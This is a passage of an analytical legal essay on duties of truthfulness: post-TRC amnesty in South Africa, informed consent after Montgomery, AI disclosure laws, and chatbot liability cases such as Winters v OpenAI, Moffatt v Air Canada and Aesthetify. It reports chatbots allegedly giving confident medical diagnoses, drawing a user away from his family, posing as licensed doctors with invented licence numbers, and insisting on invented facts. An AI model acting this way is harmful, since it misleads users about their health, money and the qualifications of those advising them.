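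The evidence so far conflicts. Lukhanyo Calata, whose father Fort was one of the Cradock Four, testified that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, told him in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a "negotiated settlement" from the talks of the early 1990s. Jeffery denied it (allAfrica, *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions*, 2026). Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denied telling a senior prosecutor to halt the cases (Thamm, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*, 2026). Mbeki also denied interfering and blamed the National Prosecuting Authority (Sokutu, *‘The NPA should take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families’*, 2026).

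The inquiry has made no final findings, and its report is due on 18 December 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law*). Whether the cause was interference or neglect, suspects who told the TRC nothing ended up about as safe from prison as those who confessed in public.

### Warning people before naming them

Public hearings exposed people to accusations of murder before any court had tried them. On Saturday 13 April 1996, Jan du Preez, a retired police brigadier, learned by letter from the TRC that a witness would implicate him at hearings starting on Monday in East London, some distance away. He was alleged to have been involved in, or to have known about, the poisoning and disappearance of "a person" in Port Elizabeth in 1981 or 1982. An identical letter concerned Nick van Rensburg, a retired colonel who was recovering from a burst appendix. Their lawyer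 asked for a postponement and for the witness statements, but the TRC refused both requests.

The TRC had a serious reason for being vague, since many witnesses were traumatised and feared intimidation, and the Act required it to protect their safety and privacy. The commission offered the two men a chance to reply in writing after the hearing.

In *Du Preez and Another v Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (1997), the appeal judges held that fairness required the TRC to give an implicated person reasonable notice of the hearing and enough detail to know what the case was about. The TRC could not imprison anyone, but its findings could ruin a reputation or lead to a prosecution, and allegations in a public hearing would gain wide publicity at once. With this information, an innocent person might be able to show immediately that he had been abroad at the time.

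The judges did not require the TRC to identify its witness, Joyce Mtimkhulu, in advance, but they thought it could have described the incident in much more detail without putting her at risk. The ruling restricted the commission's procedure and made hearings slower to arrange, but it did not limit what witnesses could reveal. Mtimkhulu remained free to tell the commission about her son's death.

### Calling an amnestied man a murderer

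Amnesty also raised the question of whether people could still tell the truth about a crime after the perpetrator had received amnesty for it. On 14 June 1986, Robert McBride, an ANC operative, set off a car bomb on the Durban beachfront that killed three women and injured 69 others. A court sentenced him to death, but the government reprieved him in 1991 and released him in 1992. He received amnesty in 2001. In 2003, he was a candidate to head the police force of Ekurhuleni, a large municipality near Johannesburg, and the newspaper *The Citizen* called him a criminal and a murderer who was unfit for the job.

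McBride sued for defamation. The Act provided that, after amnesty, a conviction was "deemed not to have taken place" for all purposes. He argued that it was therefore false to call him a murderer, and two courts agreed.

In *The Citizen 1978 (Pty) Ltd and Others v McBride* (2011), the Constitutional Court reversed the lower courts. Judge Edwin Cameron, writing for the majority, held that the amnesty provision cleared McBride's official record and restored his civil status but could not change what he had done. Parliament had based the process on truth-telling, so it was unlikely to have made true statements about history false. McBride's reading would also have been odd because the provision applied only to people with convictions. A newspaper could still have called someone a murderer if he had confessed to the TRC without standing trial.

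Mxenge's son and the sister of another murdered activist joined the case because they did not want to risk a defamation suit for describing how their relatives had died. They also invoked a right to truth, but the majority relied mainly on free expression and the purpose of the Act.

The newspaper lost in part because it had also written that McBride was not contrite, although he had apologised in his amnesty application and at a televised hearing. Cameron held that the claim was false and awarded McBride 50,000 rand. He added that nobody could raise the murders against McBride "forever and a day", because defamation law protects such comment only on matters of public interest.

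The judges disagreed about a half-truth. *The Citizen* had mentioned McBride's 1998 detention in Mozambique on suspicion of gun-running, but not that the authorities had withdrawn the charges. The majority did not hold the omission against the newspaper, largely because McBride had complained of a different meaning. Chief Justice Sandile Ngcobo thought the omission made the statement untrue. Buthelezi (2011), in *A critical review of The Citizen 1978 (Pty) Ltd v McBride*, gives the overall vote as five to three.

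### Victims' privacy

The Act gave witnesses more privacy than it gave applicants. The TRC could close a hearing to prevent harm, forbid anyone to reveal a witness's identity, and leave names out of its report. But it could not exclude victims who had an interest in the case from a closed hearing, and afterward it still had to publish the name of anyone who received amnesty.

These rules separate the facts of an abuse from the identity of the person who suffered it. A woman who described her rape in detention could add to the public record of what the police did without being publicly identified as a victim. Confidentiality can also keep useful material from historians and other families, so somebody has to decide which files to open after the commission closes. If an archive later used an AI system to answer questions about such files, the system would need to keep the same restrictions.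 It might identify a witness without naming them if it combined a village, a date and an injury.

### A similar bargain for AI developers

The TRC dealt with individuals and political crimes, so applying its lessons to AI companies requires inference. The closest parallel is protected incident reporting, in which people who promptly report a mistake receive some protection from punishment. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

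Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been giving users wrong doses for a children's medicine for three weeks. Only the developer has the logs. If reporting the error would certainly bring a large fine, its managers may be tempted to correct the model and tell nobody. A smaller penalty for prompt and complete disclosure would give them a reason to report it, and other developers could then check their own models for the same fault.

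This works only if the managers expect to be punished for staying silent. A company that sees a 5% chance of being caught and fined $10 million expects silence to cost it $500,000. If reporting would cost it more than that in lost customers, waiving the fine will not persuade it to report. South Africa seems to have had a similar experience. Many security policemen applied for amnesty around October 1996, when a court sentenced Eugene de Kock, another death squad commander, to life imprisonment. Few soldiers applied, and another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, of murder that same month. The police and the army differed in other ways, but the contrast fits Mahomed's reasoning about incentives.

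A regulator would also have to be able to tell full disclosure from partial disclosure. The TRC had investigators and search powers, and victims could contradict an applicant at the hearing. An AI regulator that saw only the company's own summary might reward a company that withheld facts, such as one that reported the wrong doses but not that staff had known about them for a month.

Some parts of the South African bargain would be hard to justify for AI. Amnesty ended victims' civil claims, which Mahomed defended as part of what a peaceful transition required. No such emergency would justify stopping a poisoned child's parents from suing a chatbot company. The amnesty also covered a period that had ended, whereas a permanent amnesty could make developers less careful about the next release. A law could avoid both problems by reducing only the regulator's penalties, and only for faults that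 the company had not hidden or repeated.

The rulings on reputation would still apply, so fairness would require telling an engineer the substance of the allegation and hearing her answer before an incident report blamed her by name. Users' conversations would need at least as much protection as witness statements.

### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** Anyone who wants amnesty must disclose it. This is a condition of a benefit and not a general duty, so a perpetrator could lawfully stay silent unless the TRC ordered him to answer.
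2. **To whom?** The applicant answered to the committee. Public hearings and the published report carried what he disclosed to victims, their families and the country.
3. **About what?** He had to disclose all relevant facts about the political offences for which he sought amnesty, committed between March 1960 and the end of apartheid.
4. **What counts as a breach?** An account that was false, or left out a relevant fact, did not meet the condition. A lack of remorse did not matter.
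5. **What is the remedy?** The committee refused amnesty, which left the applicant open to prosecution and civil claims. In practice prosecutors rarely acted, so few of those who failed the test paid for it.

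## The Montgomery case and informed consent to treatment

The families who went to South Africa's commission wanted an account of past harm, but a patient needs the truth while she can still refuse treatment. Under the rule of informed consent, a doctor must tell a patient enough to make a choice and get her agreement before treating her. Judges disagreed for decades about how much is enough. The leading British case on this question, Montgomery, concerned a birth in Scotland.

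### A birth at Bellshill

Nadine Montgomery, a molecular biology graduate, was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, which can get stuck in the mother's pelvis after the head emerges, an emergency known as shoulder dystocia.

Her consultant, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention shoulder dystocia. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set out the risks involved:

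| Risk | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% of diabetic mothers |
| Heavy bleeding in the mother | 11% of shoulder dystocia cases |
| The most severe kind of tearing | 3.8% of shoulder dystocia cases |
| Nerve injury to the baby's arm | about 0.2% of shoulder dystocia cases with diabetic mothers |
| Cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord | less than 0.1% |

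A planned caesarean would have carried an extremely small risk for Montgomery and almost none for the baby. McLellan testified that she rarely discussed shoulder dystocia because grave injuries were so uncommon. She said that if she raised it, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'", and she thought a caesarean was not in their interests.

Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan replied that she would be able to deliver vaginally, and that they could do a caesarean if difficulties arose. This reply left out the risk but sounded like a full answer, which made it silent withholding. McLellan said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically.

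On 1 October 1999 the baby's shoulders got stuck during delivery, and it took McLellan 12 minutes to free him. The lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy that affects all four of his limbs. Nobody disputed that a caesarean would have prevented the injury.

### From the doctor's standard to the patient's

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim in 2010 and again in 2013 because they judged McLellan by what other doctors would have done. Under the test from the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if others disagree. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords broadly kept this test for warnings about risk, but judges could still find a doctor negligent for omitting an obviously necessary warning, such as one about a 10% risk of a stroke. Two expert witnesses for the health board defended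 McLellan's silence, and the Scottish judges thought the risk of grave injury was too small for this exception to apply.

Seven Supreme Court judges unanimously reversed the decision. They accepted that doctors are the experts on the risks of an operation. But whether a risk is worth running also depends on the patient's values, such as how she weighs a longer life against less pain, and doctors have no special knowledge of those. The judges added that under the *Bolam* test, what a patient learned could depend on how much respect her doctor had for patients.

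They held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if, in the circumstances of the case, at least one of these is true:

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant;
- the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would probably think it significant.

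The Supreme Court refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. It also matters which risk is measured. The Scottish judges had considered the tiny chance of a grave injury to the baby, while the Supreme Court considered the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, which is a frightening emergency for the mother even if the baby is unharmed.

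This is formally a duty to take care, but it requires candour because the doctor must volunteer the information. The judges thought it illogical to make the duty depend on the patient's questions, since those who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. The patient must also be able to understand the information, so a doctor does not fulfil the duty by reciting technical detail or getting a signature on a form.

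Courts elsewhere had adopted the patient's standard long before. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a surgeon who had not told a 19-year-old about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation. It held that the patient's need for information, rather than medical custom, sets the extent of the duty. Many American states still use the professional standard. The High Court of Australia added the test about the particular patient in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about the risks of operating on that eye. Her surgeon did not mention a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that the operation would damage her good eye, and she lost her sight. Many patients might ignore such a small risk, but it mattered more to her because she had only one good eye.

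### When a doctor may stay silent

Under the therapeutic exception, a doctor may withhold information about a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The Supreme Court warned that doctors may not use the exception to stop a patient from making a choice they consider unwise. McLellan could not rely on it because she had kept the risk from a whole group of women so that they would not ask for caesareans. The Court's limit would matter to anyone who modelled an AI system's refusals on the exception.

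A patient can also choose not to know the risks. A doctor does not have to discuss them with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not, or consult an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment.

A patient whose doctor wrongly stayed silent about a risk usually wins damages only if she proves that she would have chosen differently and so avoided the injury. The trial judge did not believe that Montgomery would have chosen differently, partly because she had said she was "not arrogant enough to demand a caesarean section". The Supreme Court overturned his finding, which it rarely does. McLellan, her obstetrician, had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean if she had known of the risk, and few claimants can expect such helpful evidence from the other side. Montgomery's son received £5.25 million.

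Courts have dealt with this problem of hindsight in different ways. The court in *Canterbury* asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, so that the case would not depend on the patient's later testimony. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords was more generous to a woman whose surgeon had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of serious harm. A majority allowed her claim even though she could not show that she would never have had the operation, only that she would not have had it when she did.

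In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the duty to mention alternatives. A cardiologist had twice seen a man with chest pains, who later died. She had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him because in her professional judgment they were inappropriate. The court held that the *Bolam* test decides which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. If ten treatments are possible and the doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, considers only four reasonable, she need not mention the other six. But as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains, she cannot describe only the one she prefers of the four.

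Under the ruling, doctors do not have to describe treatments they think would do no good. The ruling also gives doctors back some control over what patients are told, and a patient cannot easily ask about an option she has never heard of.

### Telling patients about a harmful error

British law separately requires candour after treatment has gone wrong. In England, regulations to this effect came into force for National Health Service (NHS) bodies in November 2014 and for other providers in 2015. When an unintended incident causes death or significant harm, the provider must tell the patient or her family as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of what it knows, say what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. Scotland and Wales later passed similar laws.

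The duty applies even if nobody was negligent, and the family does not have to show that the information would have changed any decision. Failing to notify them can be a crime. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court ordered an NHS trust in Plymouth to pay about £12,500 for being slow to explain and apologise for the death of a 91-year-old woman after an endoscopy.

If a hospital's AI tool misread a scan and the patient suffered significant harm, the hospital would owe her an account of the error. That account would be incomplete if the hospital knew the tool had contributed and left that out.

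### A clinician who relies on an AI tool

Suppose a surgeon recommends removing a man's prostate instead of monitoring his tumour, partly because an AI tool predicts that the cancer will spread. The surgeon must tell him about the risk of incontinence, but it is less clear whether she must tell him about the tool.

The American law professor Glenn Cohen examined a similar case in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He concluded that existing American doctrine gives little support to a general duty to disclose the use of such tools. Doctors already draw on journals, colleagues and what they remember of lectures without listing them for the patient. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejected a general duty on ethical grounds in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. He warned that disclosure could let hospitals and developers escape responsibility when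 someone uses a tool badly.

Maximilian Kiener argued the other side in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (2021), saying that doctors should disclose certain risks of AI, including cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between a tool's assumptions and the individual patient. *AI in Health Care*, a note on legal risk by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises healthcare providers to go further and tell patients that they use AI, what its limitations are, that it is not a licensed provider, and how it handles their data. This is cautious advice to clients, and no court has yet required all of it.

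Under the *Montgomery* test, the error rate seems more likely to be material than the mere use of software. If the surgeon misjudges 12 tumours in 100 working alone and 8 in 100 with the tool, the tool reduces the patient's risk. The patient would still want to know that the prediction behind a major operation is sometimes wrong, however it was made. If the tool is wrong in 25% of cases like his, because its training data included few men with his type of tumour, a reasonable patient would very probably think that significant, and quoting the overall rate of 8% would mislead him.

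The use of the tool could itself be material to a particular patient. If he has told the surgeon that he does not want software to influence the decision, she knows that it matters to him. If he has not told her, *McCulloch* suggests that she need offer a decision made without the tool only if she considers that a reasonable alternative. To win damages, he would also have to prove that he would have refused the operation if he had known.

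The surgeon can disclose only what she knows or could reasonably find out. The developer may have tested the tool on different groups of patients and kept the results to itself. Informed consent puts the duty to disclose on the doctor, so the patient would need some other law to bring a claim against the developer.

American states have begun to require disclosure before courts have settled what is material. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must tell patients that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not cover messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, or tools that only advise the surgeon.

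Texas requires disclosure in more situations. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose their use of AI in a treatment or service by the date they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. These laws would require the surgeon to tell her patient about the tool, but none of them expressly requires her to tell him how often it is wrong, which is the figure most likely to change his mind.

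### A patient who asks a chatbot

Harrison Dupré's *Not a Doctor* quotes OpenAI as saying that "hundreds of millions" of people put health questions directly to a chatbot each week.

The *Montgomery* duty does not transfer easily to the company behind the chatbot. It applies to a doctor who recommends treatment to a patient in her care. She has undertaken to look after the patient, and she answers to a licensing body. A chatbot company does not operate on anyone, so it does not need the user's consent, and its terms commonly deny that it gives medical advice.

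Some users, though, treat a chatbot much as they would a doctor. They describe symptoms, upload test results and return for weeks, while the system stores details and prompts them for more. If a company designs a product to invite this, a court could find that the company owes users a duty of care without calling the relationship medical. Negligence law has long protected people from physical injury by strangers, including manufacturers.

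Accurate statements may not be enough to protect the user. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots identified 94% of conditions when researchers gave them the full clinical details. But people who used chatbots to work through similar medical scenarios chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with an ordinary search. Users left out symptoms, and the chatbots did not ask about them. A good doctor would have asked, as part of the dialogue that the *Montgomery* judges required.

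Newer models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its GPT-5.5 Instant had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%. That improvement alone would not solve the problem of missing symptoms.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, deals with a narrower falsehood. It bars developers and deployers from using terms in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. Healthcare licensing boards enforce it. The law does not regulate the quality of the advice.

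In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a similar falsehood, using its older medical licensing law. The company's users talk to invented characters, some of which had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. One gave a made-up licence number. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company points to notices in its chats saying that the characters are not real people and that users should treat everything they say as fiction. A judge might doubt that a general notice cancels a specific claim to hold a licence, particularly if the user asked whether the character was a real doctor.

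### The Florida pastor's suit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. He had seen doctors for years about bowel and pelvic problems and felt that they dismissed his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed, he began using ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model in June 2024, at first for everyday questions.

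When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT advised him to see a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT asked about his test results, drew up a treatment plan and told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly encouraged him to stay in a recliner and suggested that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had had eight to ten more.

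On 13 July 2025 blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had replied that this was "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and invasion of privacy. The failure-to-warn claim is closest to *Montgomery*. ChatGPT carried a label saying it could make mistakes and users should check important information, but Winters argues that OpenAI should have warned specifically of dangerous medical advice and the risk of becoming dependent on the chatbot. The *Montgomery* judges similarly thought a signed form could not replace an explanation the patient understood.

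The plaintiff will still have to prove that a better warning would have changed what he did. The complaint alleges that relatives urged him to seek care and that ChatGPT drew him away from them. A jury could take this as evidence of how much influence the chatbot had. OpenAI could answer that a man who ignored his family would also have ignored a longer warning.

Winters also relies on California's medical licensing law. Breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of carelessness, so OpenAI would have to show it had taken due care. But a court would first have to decide that the company practised medicine through ChatGPT. His argument under AB 489 looks weaker, because that law took effect almost six months after his injury. It also targets false signs of a human licence, while the complaint relies mainly on ChatGPT's confident, clinical tone.

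OpenAI's spokesperson replied in a statement to CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, and describes the case as the first known attempt to make a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. But the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May 2026 over drug advice and also alleged unlicensed medical practice.

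Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, build in refusals to diagnose or recommend treatment, and suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Fixed refusals would prevent some dangerous answers, but they would also withhold accurate ones from people whose doctors have not helped them. The *Montgomery* judges cited the medical information available online as a reason to stop treating patients as ignorant. A narrower remedy would require the chatbot to tell users with warning signs to seek urgent care.

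One San Francisco court is handling the case together with other suits over GPT-4o. The suits were still under way on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so Winters's account remains a set of allegations.

### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** The doctor does, including when she relies on an AI tool. After a harmful error, the British duty of candour falls on the organisation that provided the care. Winters is asking a court to impose comparable duties on a chatbot's developer.
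2. **To whom?** The duty is owed to the patient who has to decide. After an error, the family may be entitled to the account if she has died or cannot receive it.
3. **About what?** The doctor must explain the material risks of the treatment she recommends and any reasonable alternatives. The patient's perspective decides which risks are material, but medical opinion largely decides which alternatives are reasonable.
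4. **What counts as a breach?** A doctor breaches the duty if she fails to take reasonable care to inform the patient, even if everything she says is true and she means well. She may stay silent if the patient does not want to know, or if disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health.
5. **What is the remedy?** The patient can win damages for an injury that she would probably have avoided if she had known of the risk. Public authorities enforce the Californian and Texan disclosure laws, and they can act before anyone is hurt.

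## The Air Canada chatbot and false statements to customers

A doctor has to volunteer what her patient needs to know. A business owes its customers less, but it usually has to take care that what it tells them about its prices and services is accurate. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied this rule to Air Canada's chatbot.

### A discount claimed too late

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

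The chatbot's answer was wrong. Its words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the site, which said the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a flight out for 794.98 Canadian dollars and later a flight back for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned the rule on late claims.

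Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer.

### The five elements

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a liability the House of Lords recognised in *Hedley Byrne*. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

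The duty of care followed from the relationship between a service provider and its customer. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a person had given the answer, since companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

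The airline's own web page showed the statement was untrue. Rivers had less evidence of negligence, because Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked or was tested. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, mainly because it could not explain why customers should trust one page of its site over another. That reasoning concerns customers' reliance more than the airline's care. A careful company can still make a mistake, so an airline with records of regular testing might have had a better defence.

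The error may have come from a script that an employee had written rather than from a hallucination, since Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools.

Air Canada's best argument on reliance was that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule. Rivers rejected it because customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. The chatbot had also given a complete answer, with a deadline and a form to fill in, so the link looked like further reading rather than a correction.

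Rivers valued each flight at $380, added taxes and charges, and concluded that the two flights should have cost $979.48. He put the price Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. This left Moffatt roughly where a correct answer from the chatbot would have, since a customer who knew the rule could have asked for the discount before flying.

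The decision does not bind other courts, and academic lawyers were cautious about it. In an email discussion among them, Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada had relied on its conditions of carriage, but Rivers disregarded them because the airline never filed the relevant part. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered what those terms said and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer.

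### Changing the facts

Moffatt could prove almost everything with a few documents. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had said, and receipts showed what Moffatt had paid. Air Canada was both the seller and the speaker, and it had written the refund rule, so it could easily have checked the answer. The claim would have been much harder to win if any of these facts had been different.

If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would probably not have owed him a duty of care, because it was not selling the flight and had not undertaken to explain Air Canada's rules. Courts are also slower to recognise a duty of care when the only harm is financial, which makes this claim weaker than the Florida pastor's. Negligence would be harder to prove too, because an airline has one refund policy to check, while a general-purpose chatbot gets questions about every airline.

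A Chinese court has decided a case of this kind. In 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in a ruling it publicised in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The developer had displayed clear notices and used the industry's usual safeguards. The court would expect more of a service for health care or counselling.

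Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the false answer had not affected Liang's later decisions. He therefore probably would have had no claim for damages even if the university's own chatbot had invented the campus.

If Air Canada had placed a prominent warning above the chatbot's answer, Moffatt's reliance might have been unreasonable, depending on its wording. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would leave customers to check one part of the website against another, which Rivers thought they should not have to do. The airline would have a better defence if the warning stated that the chatbot could not confirm refund rules and gave a number to call before booking. The airline would lose much of that advantage if the chatbot then stated a refund rule anyway.

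Courts have differed on how much users should distrust AI. The Hangzhou court thought that Liang could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's promise, because such systems are inherently uncertain. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements about companies in the AI summaries shown with its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the Munich court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". But the claimants were the companies, and a reader's ability to check would not have protected their reputations. The ruling therefore does not settle when a customer can rely on a chatbot.

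If Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer and not bought a ticket, there would have been no loss and so no claim, although the answer would have been just as wrong. Small losses create a similar problem in practice. If a chatbot's mistake costs 10,000 customers $5 each, hardly any of them will go to a tribunal, and the company can keep most of the $50,000.

### The European directive

European consumer law deals with this problem by letting public authorities or consumer groups act before anyone has proved a loss. Article 6 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans false or deceptive statements by traders about matters such as price, the main features of a product, the trader's qualifications and the consumer's rights. The statement must also be material, meaning that it is likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a transaction they would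 not otherwise have made. Article 7 applies a similar test to the omission of information the average consumer needs.

Courts and authorities can stop such practices without proof of loss, intention or negligence. They can also require a trader to produce evidence that its claims are accurate, and treat the claims as false if it doesn't. This would make it harder for a company to do as Air Canada did and say nothing about its chatbot.

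In the leading case on one-off errors, a cable television customer in Hungary, Mr Szabó, wanted to end his contract on the last day he had already paid for, and asked his provider, UPC, when that was. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. The mistake meant he paid 5,243 forints for weeks when he also subscribed to another provider. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court cancelled the fine because UPC had made a clerical error that affected one person.

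In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that giving a wrong answer to a single customer was a misleading commercial practice. It did not matter that UPC had meant no harm, that the extra cost was small, or that the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere. The court reasoned that customers are in a weaker position than traders and would find it very hard to prove that the same thing had happened to others. National authorities could still consider the frequency of the error, the trader's intention and the harm when choosing a penalty.

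Taking care is not a defence either. Pinsent Masons describes an earlier case in which a travel company claimed in its brochure to have exclusive rights to certain hotels on certain dates. Its contracts forbade the hotels to sell those rooms to others without its consent, but the claim turned out to be wrong. The EU's judges held that a practice that meets the test for misleading consumers is unfair even if the trader was diligent.

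For false statements, this comes close to a duty of truthfulness, because the trader's beliefs and efforts do not excuse a false statement. Businesses can tolerate the duty because it covers a limited range of subjects, most of which they are well placed to check. If it applied to all of a general-purpose chatbot's output, almost any false answer that mattered to someone would put the developer in breach.

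The directive would treat the variations on Moffatt's case differently. A customer who bought nothing could still complain to an authority, because the false answer only has to be likely to affect a decision. A warning would matter only if it changed what the average consumer understood. The general-purpose chatbot remains the hardest case, because the directive covers only statements directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Its developer could argue that a remark about an airline's refunds doesn't promote anything the developer sells, and a claimant could reply that the chatbot's answers are the developer's product.

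Since May 2022 an amendment has also required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation.

### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

In May 2026 a German court applied these rules to the chatbot of Aesthetify, a Recklinghausen company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 the chatbot told someone that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

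The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW demanded that the clinic sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if this happened again. The clinic switched the chatbot off and had it modified to block such answers, but refused to sign. The organisation then sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the clinic's own conduct. It also said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's texts, which contained no false claim about the two men. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control its answers, as the quick repair had shown. They compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's highest civil court had already treated as the conduct of the company offering it.

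The clinic would have been liable even if it had not been careless, but the judges thought it had been. Patients considering cosmetic treatment were obviously likely to ask about qualifications, and the clinic should have foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The judges left open whether a company would also be liable if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. In their view, many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. The judges cited no study for this. Their stronger argument was that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust it.

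The court banned the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the organisation €260 for its warning letter. It also gave permission to appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

Aesthetify fixed its chatbot partly by instructing it to answer questions about specialists neutrally and by filtering out the German word for a specialist. This prevents the false statement, but a chatbot that avoids the question may withhold something patients need to know without telling them it is doing so. It would be safer for the chatbot to decline openly and link to the doctors' profiles.

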